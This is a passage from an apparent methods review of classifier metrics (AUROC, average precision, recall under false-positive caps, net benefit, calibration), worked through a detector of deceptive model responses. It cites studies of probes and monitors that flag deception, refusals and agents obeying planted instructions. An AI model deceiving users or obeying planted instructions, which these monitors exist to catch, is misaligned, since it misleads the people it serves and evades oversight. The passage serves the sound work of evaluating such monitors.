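Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant across the three prevalences, and the best classifier still ranked first. Both results assume that the kinds of positive and negative cases stay the same when prevalence changes. Baygin and colleagues warn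 that this is rarely true of real data.

### AUROC from yes/no labels

All of this assumes that the classifier gives a score. Many judges print only yes or no, and statistical software will compute an AUROC from those labels anyway. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, works out what the result means. A pair is in the right order when the classifier flags the positive and passes the negative, which has a probability of recall × specificity. It is a tie when the classifier flags both or neither. Counting ties as half gives

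AUROC = recall × specificity + ½ [recall × (1 − specificity) + (1 − recall) × specificity] = ½ (recall + specificity).

In the example, 450 of the 736 pairs are in the right order and 280 are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (450 + 140)/736, or 0.802, which equals the balanced accuracy.

A yes/no judge's AUROC is not "threshold-free", because the judge's training and prompt have already set a threshold. A stricter prompt would produce a different recall, specificity and AUROC. The ROC curve has only one real point, which the software joins to the two corners with straight lines. Muschelli objects that these lines suggest trade-offs the classifier cannot achieve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, note that a weighted coin flip between two classifiers can reach any point on the line between them. For a yes/no judge, that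 would mean randomly flagging some of the responses it passed, which few users would want.

The treatment of ties matters much more when the AUROC is computed from labels than from scores. Muschelli analyzed one table of 169 cases with several statistics packages. Most reported an AUROC of 0.604, but one Stata command reported 0.364 because it gave no credit for ties. That figure equals recall × specificity, and it makes a better-than-chance predictor look worse than chance. The same rule would give the example classifier an AUROC of 0.611.

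Comparisons between judges and probes can go wrong in the same way. A paper might report an AUROC of 0.90 for a probe and 0.80 for a yes/no judge even though the judge makes exactly the same decisions as the probe at the probe's threshold. Similarly, the example classifier's decisions stay the same when its scores are discarded. Muschelli suggests comparing recall and specificity at a chosen threshold instead. If the judge's token probabilities are available, it is better to compute the AUROC from those.

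### The precision-recall curve

The same ranked list also gives the precision-recall curve. Its usual summary is average precision (AP), which Baygin and colleagues define as

AP = Σ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) × Pₘ,

where Rₘ and Pₘ are the recall and precision at the m-th distinct score, counting from the highest. Only a deceptive response can raise recall, and here each one raises it by 1/8. Average precision is therefore the mean of the precision column in the table, or 0.680.

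An AUROC of 0.5 always means that the ranking is no better than random. For average precision, the random baseline is roughly the prevalence, so 0.680 has to be compared with 0.08. Baygin and colleagues point out that random rankings score above the prevalence on average, which makes the prevalence too low a baseline in small test sets. With one positive and one negative, the prevalence is 0.5, but the two possible orders have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, a mean of 0.75. For 8 positives among 100 cases, the mean over all possible orders is 0.119, almost 50% above the prevalence.

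Average precision changes with prevalence even when the classifier doesn't, because its baseline changes. When Baygin and colleagues repeated the negatives in a balanced set 99 times, average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while the AUROC stayed at 0.866. Yet 0.354 is the more impressive result compared with a random ranking, whose average precision was 0.512 in the balanced set and 0.011 in the set with repeated negatives.

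Richardson and colleagues tried to remove the effect of prevalence on average precision by subtracting the prevalence, dividing by it, or rescaling the range between it and 1. None of these worked in general, because the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. For Baygin and colleagues' two sets, dividing gives 1.8 and 35, and rescaling gives 0.77 and 0.35. Average precisions from test sets with different prevalences are therefore not comparable, even with a correction.

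A more elaborate alternative is the area under the precision-recall-gain curve, which Flach and Kull proposed in 2015. It transforms both axes so that a random classifier scores zero at any prevalence, but it works poorly on small test sets. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, includes a partial version because the full area is often ill-defined when the sample is small and positives are rare. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, found that the area has no lower limit. One model had a median score of 0.87 across species but scored −71.6 on its worst.

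### Which area to use when positives are rare

Many researchers believe that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is better than AUROC when positives are rare. The argument goes back at least to Davis and Goadrich, who warned that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of an algorithm on skewed data. When there are very many negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate but can greatly reduce precision.

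Davis and Goadrich also proved that, on a given test set, one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. The choice of curve can therefore change which classifier looks better only when the curves cross. They constructed such a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
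| Ranking II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Ranking I puts about half of the positives at the very top and ranks the rest poorly. The figures for ranking II are consistent with positives spread evenly through the first 520 places. Someone who reads only the first 20 cases would find about ten positives with ranking I and probably one or none with ranking II.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the same argument with simulated and real data. They simulated 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At a recall of 0.5, one classifier produced 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one, so its precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but its ROC curve was the same in both. A second classifier had the same AUROC of 0.8 but ranked more positives near the top, and it scored better only on the precision-recall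 curve.

They also retested five tools that search for microRNA genes. On a set from a worm genome, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and the highest AUPRC, 0.106. Even the highest AUPRC is low, but a reader who saw only the AUROCs could easily have expected most of the tools' positive predictions to be right.

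These results establish two things, that AUROC is a poor guide to precision and that it gives no special weight to the top of the list. They don't establish that AUPRC is the better way to choose between models whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that general rule. They write the two areas in the same form:

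AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

FPR is the false-positive rate, and the flag rate is the share of all cases that score above the threshold t. E is the average over thresholds drawn from the scores of the positives, which in the example are the eight rows of the first table. The first formula follows from the strips under the ROC curve, as shown earlier. The second follows because P(negative) × FPR / flag rate is the share of flagged cases that are negative, which is one minus precision.

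Apart from the constant P(negative), the formulas for AUROC and AUPRC differ only in that AUPRC divides by the flag rate. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to false positives near the top of the list, where the classifier has flagged few cases, while AUROC weights all false positives equally.

McDermott and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, swapping a positive with the negative directly above it. In the example, any such swap raises the AUROC by 1/736, or 0.0014. Swapping places 4 and 5 raises average precision by 0.025, while swapping places 54 and 55 raises it by 0.0003. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that AUPRC always gains more from the higher swap, but for average precision on a finite list this is only a strong tendency. Moving the k-th positive up one place from r adds k/[r(r − 1)], divided by the number of positives, which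 usually shrinks further down the list. But if nine honest responses come first, followed by nine deceptive, one honest and one deceptive, the lower swap adds more than twice as much as the upper one.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, or when missing a positive is very harmful, as in cancer screening. In the latter case, the user will set a low threshold, so the positives that the model ranks low matter most. The paper recommends AUPRC when false positives are the more serious mistake, as when a laboratory can afford to test only a few candidate drugs.

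Their third argument is that AUPRC can unfairly favor groups in which positives are more common. Most of the high scores will belong to such a group, so improving AUPRC will mostly mean improving the ranking within it. In their simulation, one group had 5% positives and the other 1%. Choosing changes by AUPRC favored the first group and in one version made the ranking of the second group worse, while choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the two groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew with the gap between them. A deception detector could have the same problem if it were tested on a mixture of tasks, some of which provoke far more deception than others.

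"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" rejects the widespread claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better score than the area under the ROC curve when classes are imbalanced. Its automated search of 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve for skewed data but never said that the area under it was the better score.

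Later papers still make the older argument. *VAE-Inf* (2026), on classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUPRC is more informative under severe imbalance. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues more carefully that AUROC favors neither class but does not reflect the number of errors. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, a study of clinical data, reports that AUROC can hide low sensitivity for the rarer class. This is a good reason to report other metrics alongside AUROC, but not a reason to avoid using AUROC to compare models.

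*Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks, comes closest to new evidence for AUPRC. On many networks, the two areas ranked the methods quite differently when the test set had ten negatives for every positive, and the paper recommends AUPRC for such sets. McDermott and colleagues' formula explains the disagreement. When positives are rarer, the flag rate near the top of the list is smaller, so AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes there. Prevalence therefore affects how far the two areas diverge, but that doesn't show which is right.

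AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of deceptive and honest responses, which is a less neutral choice than it sounds for detectors of rare deception. The example classifier falls 0.101 short of a perfect AUROC, and 64% of that shortfall comes from one deceptive response ranked 55th. A reviewer would have to read 47 honest responses to catch it. A team that can read only ten or twenty responses has no use for that part of the curve, so average precision is closer to what the team needs. This is because false alarms use up reading time, and rarity makes the problem worse by increasing the number of false alarms per catch.

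Richardson and colleagues also focus on the top of the list by computing the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is below 0.1. They rescale this area so that a random ranking still scores 0.5. In their simulations, this partial AUROC distinguished two classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair and did not change with prevalence.

Another drawback of average precision is that, when positives are few, a single odd response or wrong label can change it by more than most of the differences researchers want to measure. If the lowest-ranked honest response in the example had instead received the highest score, average precision would have fallen from 0.680 to 0.510, while the AUROC would have fallen by 0.011.

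### Judges that rate on a short scale

Average precision is one of several ways to compute an area under the precision-recall curve. Some software instead joins the points with straight lines and adds up the trapezoids below them. The two methods give nearly the same result when scores are finely graded. Baygin and colleagues found 0.354 for average precision and 0.353 for the trapezoids in their set with 1% positives. When they rounded the scores to 7 distinct values, average precision fell to 0.230 and the trapezoid area rose to 0.412.

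Straight lines between points are correct on a ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives, in which a classifier has 5 true and 5 false positives at one threshold and 10 true and 30 false positives at the next. Precision falls from 0.50 to 0.25 while recall rises from 0.25 to 0.50. If false positives increase evenly between the two thresholds, the classifier has 15 false positives when it has 7 true ones. Its precision is then 0.318, but the straight line gives 0.40 at the same recall. The error grows when the points are far apart. In their most extreme case, with a single point at a recall of 0.02, straight lines give an area of 0.50 and the correct curve gives 0.031.

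A yes/no judge gives the fewest possible points on a precision-recall curve. Without the example classifier's scores, its average precision is 0.625 × 0.714 + 0.375 × 0.08, or 0.476. For the same decisions, the trapezoid area is 0.685, using the usual convention that precision is 1 at a recall of 0, and Davis and Goadrich's method gives about 0.51.

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 has at most four useful thresholds, and one that can give any number between 0 and 1 may still use only a few values. When positives are rare, a single rating may cover several deceptive responses and dozens of honest ones, which leaves a wide gap between points on the precision-recall curve. Depending on how their software fills that gap, two papers could test the same judge on the same responses and report "AUPRC" values that differ by more than the gap between a good judge and a mediocre one. Results for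 such judges should therefore include the method of calculation and the number of distinct scores. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) follows part of this practice. It reports AUROC and average precision together, names the software, and explains the choice of the step-wise calculation, which avoids the overestimate from drawing straight lines between points.

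## The case for recall at a fixed false-positive rate and for counting the cost of errors

Once someone sets a classifier's threshold, only one point on its ROC curve affects anyone, so a report could concentrate on performance at that point. Security researchers do this by capping the false-positive rate and reporting the recall achieved within that limit. Medical statisticians assign a weight to each kind of error and compare the weighted totals.

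### Recall under a cap on false alarms

Capping the false-positive rate spread through security and privacy testing. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attack could have high average accuracy and still identify no training records at a realistic threshold. Carlini's group recommended reporting recall at a very low false-positive rate, such as one below 0.1%, and other privacy researchers adopted the practice. Chegini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to filters for harmful text. A filter with a 10% false-positive rate blocks one harmless request in ten, and they argue that the rate often has to stay below 1%.

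Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of positives that score above a threshold set so that no more than 1% of negatives lie above it. In the example, 1% of the 92 honest responses is less than one response, so the threshold has to be above every honest response. Three of the 8 deceptive responses score above that threshold, so recall is 0.375. Higher caps on the false-positive rate give the following results on the ranked list from the previous section.

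| Cap on the false-positive rate | False alarms allowed | Deceptive responses caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 2% | 1 | 4 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 4 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 0.750 |
| 20% | 18 | 7 | 0.875 |

This calculation uses the test set twice, once to place the threshold and once to measure recall, so the classifier meets the false-positive cap automatically. In use, the threshold is set before new responses arrive, and the false-positive rate on them may differ. It is better to set the threshold on one collection of negatives, keep it fixed, and report recall along with the false-positive rate on another collection.

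The false-positive rate on new data can differ greatly from the rate a threshold was set to achieve. Gao used 100 calibration scenarios to set a threshold for the AgentDojo probe that gave 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate was below 10%. The probe then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new scenarios (18.7%). If the calibration and test scenarios had come from the same population, a result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.002, so the two sets probably differed in kind. Choosing the threshold on the test scenarios would have hidden this mismatch.

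### High AUROC, low recall

Two probes with almost the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at a low false-positive rate. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception, high-stakes requests, and agreement with a user's false belief. On 500 high-stakes and 500 low-stakes requests held out from training, two of the probes had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968, but their recalls at a 1% false-positive rate were 0.398 and 0.684. On a set of arithmetic questions, also with 500 cases per class, two probes with AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.861 had recalls of 0.200 and 0.050.

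With 500 negatives, AUROC weighs all of them equally, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on where the five or six highest-scoring ones fall. The probe with the highest AUROC may not have the highest recall at a low false-positive rate. On 2,984 real conversations, the probe with the highest AUROC (0.774) caught 5.1% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.755 caught 7.3%. Both recalls are too low to be of much use, which is not obvious from the AUROCs.

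The gap also appears in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of simulated office and shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues replayed each agent's transcript through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and scored every token the agent wrote with a logistic regression on the model's activations. Each run's score was its highest token score. For outright false claims, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall on 37 positive runs, as given earlier, was 0.568 at a 2% false-positive rate and 0.189 at 1%. A combined detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and recalls of 0.359 and 0.179 at the same rates on 39 positive runs.

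The probe's performance is worse than those figures suggest, because recall is measured per run and the false-positive rate per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each of 16 honest turns had an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, 28% of honest runs would contain at least one false alarm. False alarms within a run probably cluster, which would lower the figure. As Gao points out, the rate per run lies between the rate for one turn and that rate times the number of turns, here between 2% and 32%. Estimating the cost of interrupted runs requires the false-positive rate per run.

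Chegini and colleagues found that a change can improve a classifier's accuracy but make it worse when few false positives are allowed. They had language models label text as safe or unsafe, and answers as faithful or unfaithful to a source document, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. In both cases, they took the score from the label's token probabilities. They tested on nine safety datasets and six faithfulness datasets and averaged the results, weighted by dataset size.

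Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by up to 11.1 percentage points among the models with extra training for the task. But for a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training in safety classification, it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. With reasoning, that model caught 76.9% of unsafe text at its default threshold of 0.5 but also flagged 15.3% of safe text. On XSTest, one of the nine sets, every published recall is a multiple of 1/78, which implies 78 unsafe responses. The model with reasoning caught 76 of them at the default threshold and none at a 1% false-positive rate.

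Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the model at each point in its reasoning and measured the probability it gave to "unsafe". For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. No threshold can separate mistakes from correct detections when both score equally high.

The effect did not hold on CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-positive rate at the default threshold was only 2.4%, so it made few confident mistakes. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. These results are a reason to measure recall at the intended false-positive rate, since accuracy would have favored reasoning on most datasets whatever the rate.

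Gao required, in advance, a recall of at least 0.80 under false-positive caps of both 5% and 10%. Monitors for four tasks all fell short. The first two rows below are for monitors that combine activations with text features, and the other two are for monitors that use activations alone.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Negatives used to set the threshold | Recall, 5% cap | Recall, 10% cap |
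|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 69 | 0.642 | 0.742 |
| A model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 372 | 0.719 | 0.782 |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.803 | 100 | 0.053 | 0.526 |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The test set for refusals had 969 requests. The one for planted instructions had 38 positive scenarios, and recall on it was 0.526 at a false-positive rate of 18.7%, so that figure is not the recall at a 10% cap.

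Gao chose the bar of 0.80 and does not present it as right for every use. Part of the shortfall comes from how cautiously Gao set the thresholds. With only 69 negatives for calibration, Gao had to place the threshold at the highest negative score to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below 5%. On the test set, the high-stakes monitor then had a recall of 0.642 at a false-positive rate of only 0.7%. More calibration data could have allowed a lower threshold, with higher recall and a false-positive rate still below 5%.

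In an exploratory test in the same study, Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall under the 10% cap rose from 0.778 to 0.811, with fewer false alarms. A researcher choosing by AUROC would have kept the original probe, even though it did worse under the cap. The evidence is weak because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% cap lowered recall from 0.719 to 0.574.

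### One false alarm in 92

The main objection to a strict cap is that small test sets cannot measure such low false-positive rates. With 92 honest responses, one false alarm gives a rate of 1.09%. Caps of 1%, 0.5% and 0.01% therefore all allow zero false alarms and give the same recall of 0.375. Reporting this as "recall at a 1% false-positive rate" implies more precision than the data support.

Recall also depends entirely on the highest-scoring honest response, which ranks fourth in the example. If it had ranked fifth, four deceptive responses would have scored above every honest one, and recall would have been 0.5. If it had ranked first, recall would have been zero. A reviewer who mislabels one deceptive response as honest can also reduce recall to zero.

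Nor does a clean result mean that the false-positive rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the n honest responses are independent. The chance that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate is hard to reconcile with a clean result when this chance is below 5%, so the highest plausible rate solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 92 honest responses the rule gives 3.3%, and the exact solution is 3.2%. A classifier that raises no false alarms on the example set could therefore have a true false-positive rate three times the 1% cap. At its stricter setting, the final-token probe raised no false alarms on Gao's 75 negative scenarios, and the exact 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs up to 4.8%. The rule of three gives 4%, which is lower because the rule leaves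 a 5% probability above its limit and the interval leaves 2.5%.

By the same equation, a test needs 59 independent negatives with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%. Gao applied this requirement when setting thresholds. The browser agent had only 23 negatives, too few even for a 10% cap, which needs 29, so Gao set no threshold for it and reported no recall. A 1% cap needs 299 negatives with no false alarms, or 473 with one.

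Bajwa and Poesio also omitted recall at a 1% false-positive rate for any set with fewer than 100 negatives, marking it "n/a (<100 neg)" in their tables. One such set has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers. Four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on it, so their recall "at 1%" could have looked impressive, but it would have meant recall with zero false alarms among the 27 honest answers.

Printing "n/a" is better than printing a number nobody can interpret, but a minimum of 100 negatives is low, because one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Printing "n/a" also discards a potentially useful result, since recall at zero false alarms in 27 negatives is well defined if it is labeled that way. For the example set, "3 of 8 caught with no false alarms in 92, and 5 of 8 with 2" is more informative than either a recall at 1% or a blank.

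A shortage of honest responses is usually easy to fix, unlike a shortage of deceptive ones, because most models produce many honest responses. But these must resemble the responses the monitor will see. Gao's 100 calibration scenarios were enough for a 10% cap on the false-positive rate, but the threshold still failed on the test scenarios.

### Putting a price on errors

Capping the false-positive rate at 1% does not explain why 1% is the right limit. In the example, the classifier would catch a fourth deceptive response if the team accepted one false alarm. A 1% cap rules this out, which makes sense only if catching a deceptive response is worth less than avoiding a single false alarm, a view few teams would endorse.

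Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to fixed limits. They write that requiring at least 90% sensitivity, though it sounds reasonable, can lead to very different thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity. They would instead derive the threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake does.

Their measure of choice is net benefit. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after weighting each false positive by how much harm it does compared with the good done by a true positive:

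net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of cases and t is the probability of deception at which the team would be indifferent between reading a response and skipping it. If the team is willing to read up to ten flagged responses to find one deceptive response, it accepts up to nine false alarms per catch. Then t is 0.1, and each false alarm counts as 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of a catch.

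For the example classifier, with 5 catches and 2 false alarms in 100 responses, net benefit is 0.05 − 0.02/9, or 0.048. This is the same net benefit as catching 4.8 deceptive responses per 100 with no false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0. Flagging everything gives 0.08 − 0.92/9, or −0.022, so with this weighting, reading every response is worse than reading none.

Net benefit also ranks two classifiers that balanced accuracy left almost tied. The second classifier described earlier caught 6 deceptive responses and flagged 13 honest ones. If one catch is worth nine false alarms, its net benefit is 0.046, slightly below the first classifier's 0.048. It catches one more deceptive response than the first but raises 11 more false alarms, so a team should prefer it only if they would accept more than 11 false alarms for one extra catch. Choosing between the two requires a decision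 about that number. Using balanced accuracy makes the decision implicitly, because it weighted one miss the same as 11.5 false alarms.

Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a study of 894 women, 434 had malignant tumors. At a threshold of 10%, the model put 414 of them in the high-risk group, along with 164 women whose tumors were benign. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for performing advanced surgery on every woman. The gain was small, despite an AUROC of 0.91, because a 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation.

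It is difficult to decide how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries settled on a range of thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 false positives per true positive. Van Calster and colleagues therefore plot net benefit across the whole range as a decision curve, and look for a model that has a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one at every threshold. Developers of deception monitors have no such agreed range. Gao acknowledges not measuring the cost of a human review or a wrongly blocked action.

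A cap on the false-positive rate can be a reasonable substitute for weighing the harm of errors when staff time is the constraint. If reviewers can read 50 flagged responses a day and nearly all responses are honest, limiting false alarms nearly amounts to limiting workload. A team can then base the cap on reviewers' capacity, without estimating the harm done by an undetected lie. It would still help to check the tradeoff between false alarms and undetected lies that the cap implies.

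### Calibration

Net benefit uses t both as the threshold and to set the weight, so it works as intended only if the scores are well-calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of x, a share x are positive. A calibration plot shows the observed share against the predicted probability, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal.

AUROC does not change when scores are rescaled, so it cannot detect poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if ADNEX's probabilities were all divided by 100, following the model would mean forgoing advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. The actual model underestimated risk less severely, with 23% more malignant tumors than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

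A review of 32 performance measures recommends four things as essential for a medical prediction model: AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each class. The review assessed each measure on two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. It should also be either purely statistical or a full account of costs, not an unstated mixture. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

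F1 is not proper because an incorrect model can outscore the correct one. Van Calster and colleagues saw something like this when they adjusted ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients better. Every strictly proper measure improved and the semi-proper ones "did not change", while F1, accuracy and MCC got worse at the same 10% threshold. F1 fails the other condition because ignoring true negatives implies an unstated judgment about costs. The review faults AUPRC for the same reason, as well as the partial AUROC that Richardson and colleagues prefer.

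This verdict is harsher than the evidence requires for a detector that gives only labels. A proper measure rewards correct probabilities, and such a detector gives none to assess. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, MCC, recall and specificity are also improper at most thresholds, although the review allows papers to report recall and specificity together as a description. The stronger complaint against F1 is that it hides how much weight it gives to false positives relative to false negatives.

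A small test set also can't support all four. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class, and note that comparing the calibration of two models often takes more. With 8 deceptive responses, a calibration plot is mostly noise. The plot of scores by class remains the most useful, since a reader can look at 100 individual dots and quickly see that one deceptive response ranks far below the rest.

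### The price hidden in an F1 threshold

Baygin and colleagues show what happens when developers tune a threshold for F1 but the real costs of errors differ from the weights F1 gives them. They added a validation set of the same size and prevalence to the 2,000 constructed test cases described earlier, and assumed that a missed positive costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. They used each of five rules to choose a threshold on the validation cases, then applied it unchanged to the test cases. The last column gives the total cost on the test cases, measured in false alarms.

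| Rule | Threshold | Misses | False alarms | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 44 | 67 | 0.738 | 947 |
| Default | 0.500 | 36 | 108 | 0.695 | 828 |
| Highest Youden's J | 0.415 | 22 | 176 | 0.643 | 616 |
| Lowest cost | 0.353 | 16 | 239 | 0.591 | 559 |
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 0.280 | 10 | 348 | 0.515 | 548 |

Ranking the five thresholds by F1 exactly reverses their ranking by cost, so the threshold with the highest F1 has the highest cost. At an F1 of 0.738, one more catch raises the score by about as much as 1.7 false alarms lower it, but in the scenario a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms. If a miss cost less than about five false alarms, the threshold with the highest F1 would have the lowest cost of the five. Tuning for F1 therefore implicitly sets how many false alarms a miss is worth, and that number can be badly wrong for a detector of serious harm.

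The rule that minimized cost on the validation cases came second on the test cases, by 11 units out of more than 500, even though each set had 200 positives. On a set with 8 positives, the threshold with the lowest measured cost could easily be far from the best, which is another reason to choose the threshold on separate data.

The thresholds also show that the scores in this scenario are not calibrated probabilities. If they were, flagging every case with a score above 1/21, or 0.048, would give the lowest expected cost, because at that probability the expected cost of a miss equals that of a false alarm. The threshold with the lowest cost on the validation cases was 0.353. A developer who treated the scores as probabilities and used 0.048 would have flagged far too many cases.

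### Judges that return only a label

Both approaches require an adjustable threshold, which many LLM judges don't have. A judge that outputs only labels has just one real point on its ROC curve, so nobody can move it to a 1% false-positive rate. If the example classifier output only labels, its false-positive rate would be fixed at 2.2%. The straight lines that software draws on the ROC curve would still give a recall of 0.29 at 1%, but a team could achieve that only by ignoring more than half of the classifier's flags, chosen at random.

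A judge's stated confidence can be a poor substitute for its token probabilities when false positives must be rare. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a number from 0 to 100 with each verdict and compared it with the token probabilities. Without reasoning, average recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the nine safety sets was 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence, which had zero recall on five of the nine. The two scores ranked the cases similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Stated confidence seems to fail among the highest-scored cases, where the model gives many cases the same few numbers and no threshold can separate those with the same score.

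Of the four items that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, a team can compute only net benefit for a labels-only judge. Once the team decides how many false alarms it would accept per catch, it can calculate net benefit from the judge's counts and compare it with flagging everything and flagging nothing. But the judge's decisions don't change with that number. A team that would accept 20 false alarms per catch gets the same decisions as a team that would accept only 2, and at least one of them would be better served by a different threshold. Changing the prompt might shift the balance between catches and false alarms, but every new prompt is in effect a new classifier whose recall and false-positive rate need measuring again.

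## Results when positives are rarer in use than in the test set

Test sets usually contain a larger share of positives than real use does, because rare positives take a lot of reviewing to find. If one response in 200 is deceptive, reviewers must read about 1,600 responses to find 8 deceptive ones. Builders of test sets therefore add positives or leave out negatives, and the resulting set is called "enriched". The example set, with 8 deceptive responses in 100, would be enriched for a model that deceives in 0.5% of its responses.

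### Precision at a different prevalence

Recall concerns only the deceptive responses and the false-positive rate only the honest ones, so changing the mix of the two does not in itself change either rate. Precision depends on the mix. Suppose a classifier reads n responses, of which a share π are deceptive. It catches π × recall × n of them and raises (1 − π) × false-positive rate × n false alarms. Precision is the catches divided by all the flags, and n cancels:

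precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate].

The table applies this to the example classifier, which has a recall of 0.625 and a false-positive rate of 0.022, for 10,000 responses.

| Prevalence | Deceptive responses | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 800 | 500 | 200 | 0.714 |
| 2% | 200 | 125 | 213 | 0.370 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 31 | 216 | 0.126 |
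| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 217 | 0.028 |

The number of true positives falls in proportion to prevalence, while the number of false positives hardly changes because nearly all the responses in every row are honest.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged response is deceptive equal the odds before flagging, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. That ratio is 28.75 for the example classifier. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the odds before flagging are 1 to 199, so the ratio must be 199 for half the flags to be correct. With the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.31%, and 92 honest responses are too few to verify a rate that low.

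Small test sets make these projections very uncertain. Two false alarms in 92 give a 95% Wilson interval for the false-positive rate of 0.6% to 7.6%. At 0.5% prevalence, precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.34, even if the recall of 0.625 were exact. The stricter threshold caught 3 deceptive responses with no false alarms, so the formula gives it a precision of 1 at any prevalence. But its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%, which would make its precision 0.06 at 0.5% prevalence.

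### Which scores move

Baygin and colleagues took a classifier with a recall of 0.800 and a specificity of 0.900 and varied only the share of positives among 10,000 cases. Their counts give these scores:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 10% | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.559 | 0.890 | 0.850 |
| 1% | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.225 | 0.899 | 0.850 |
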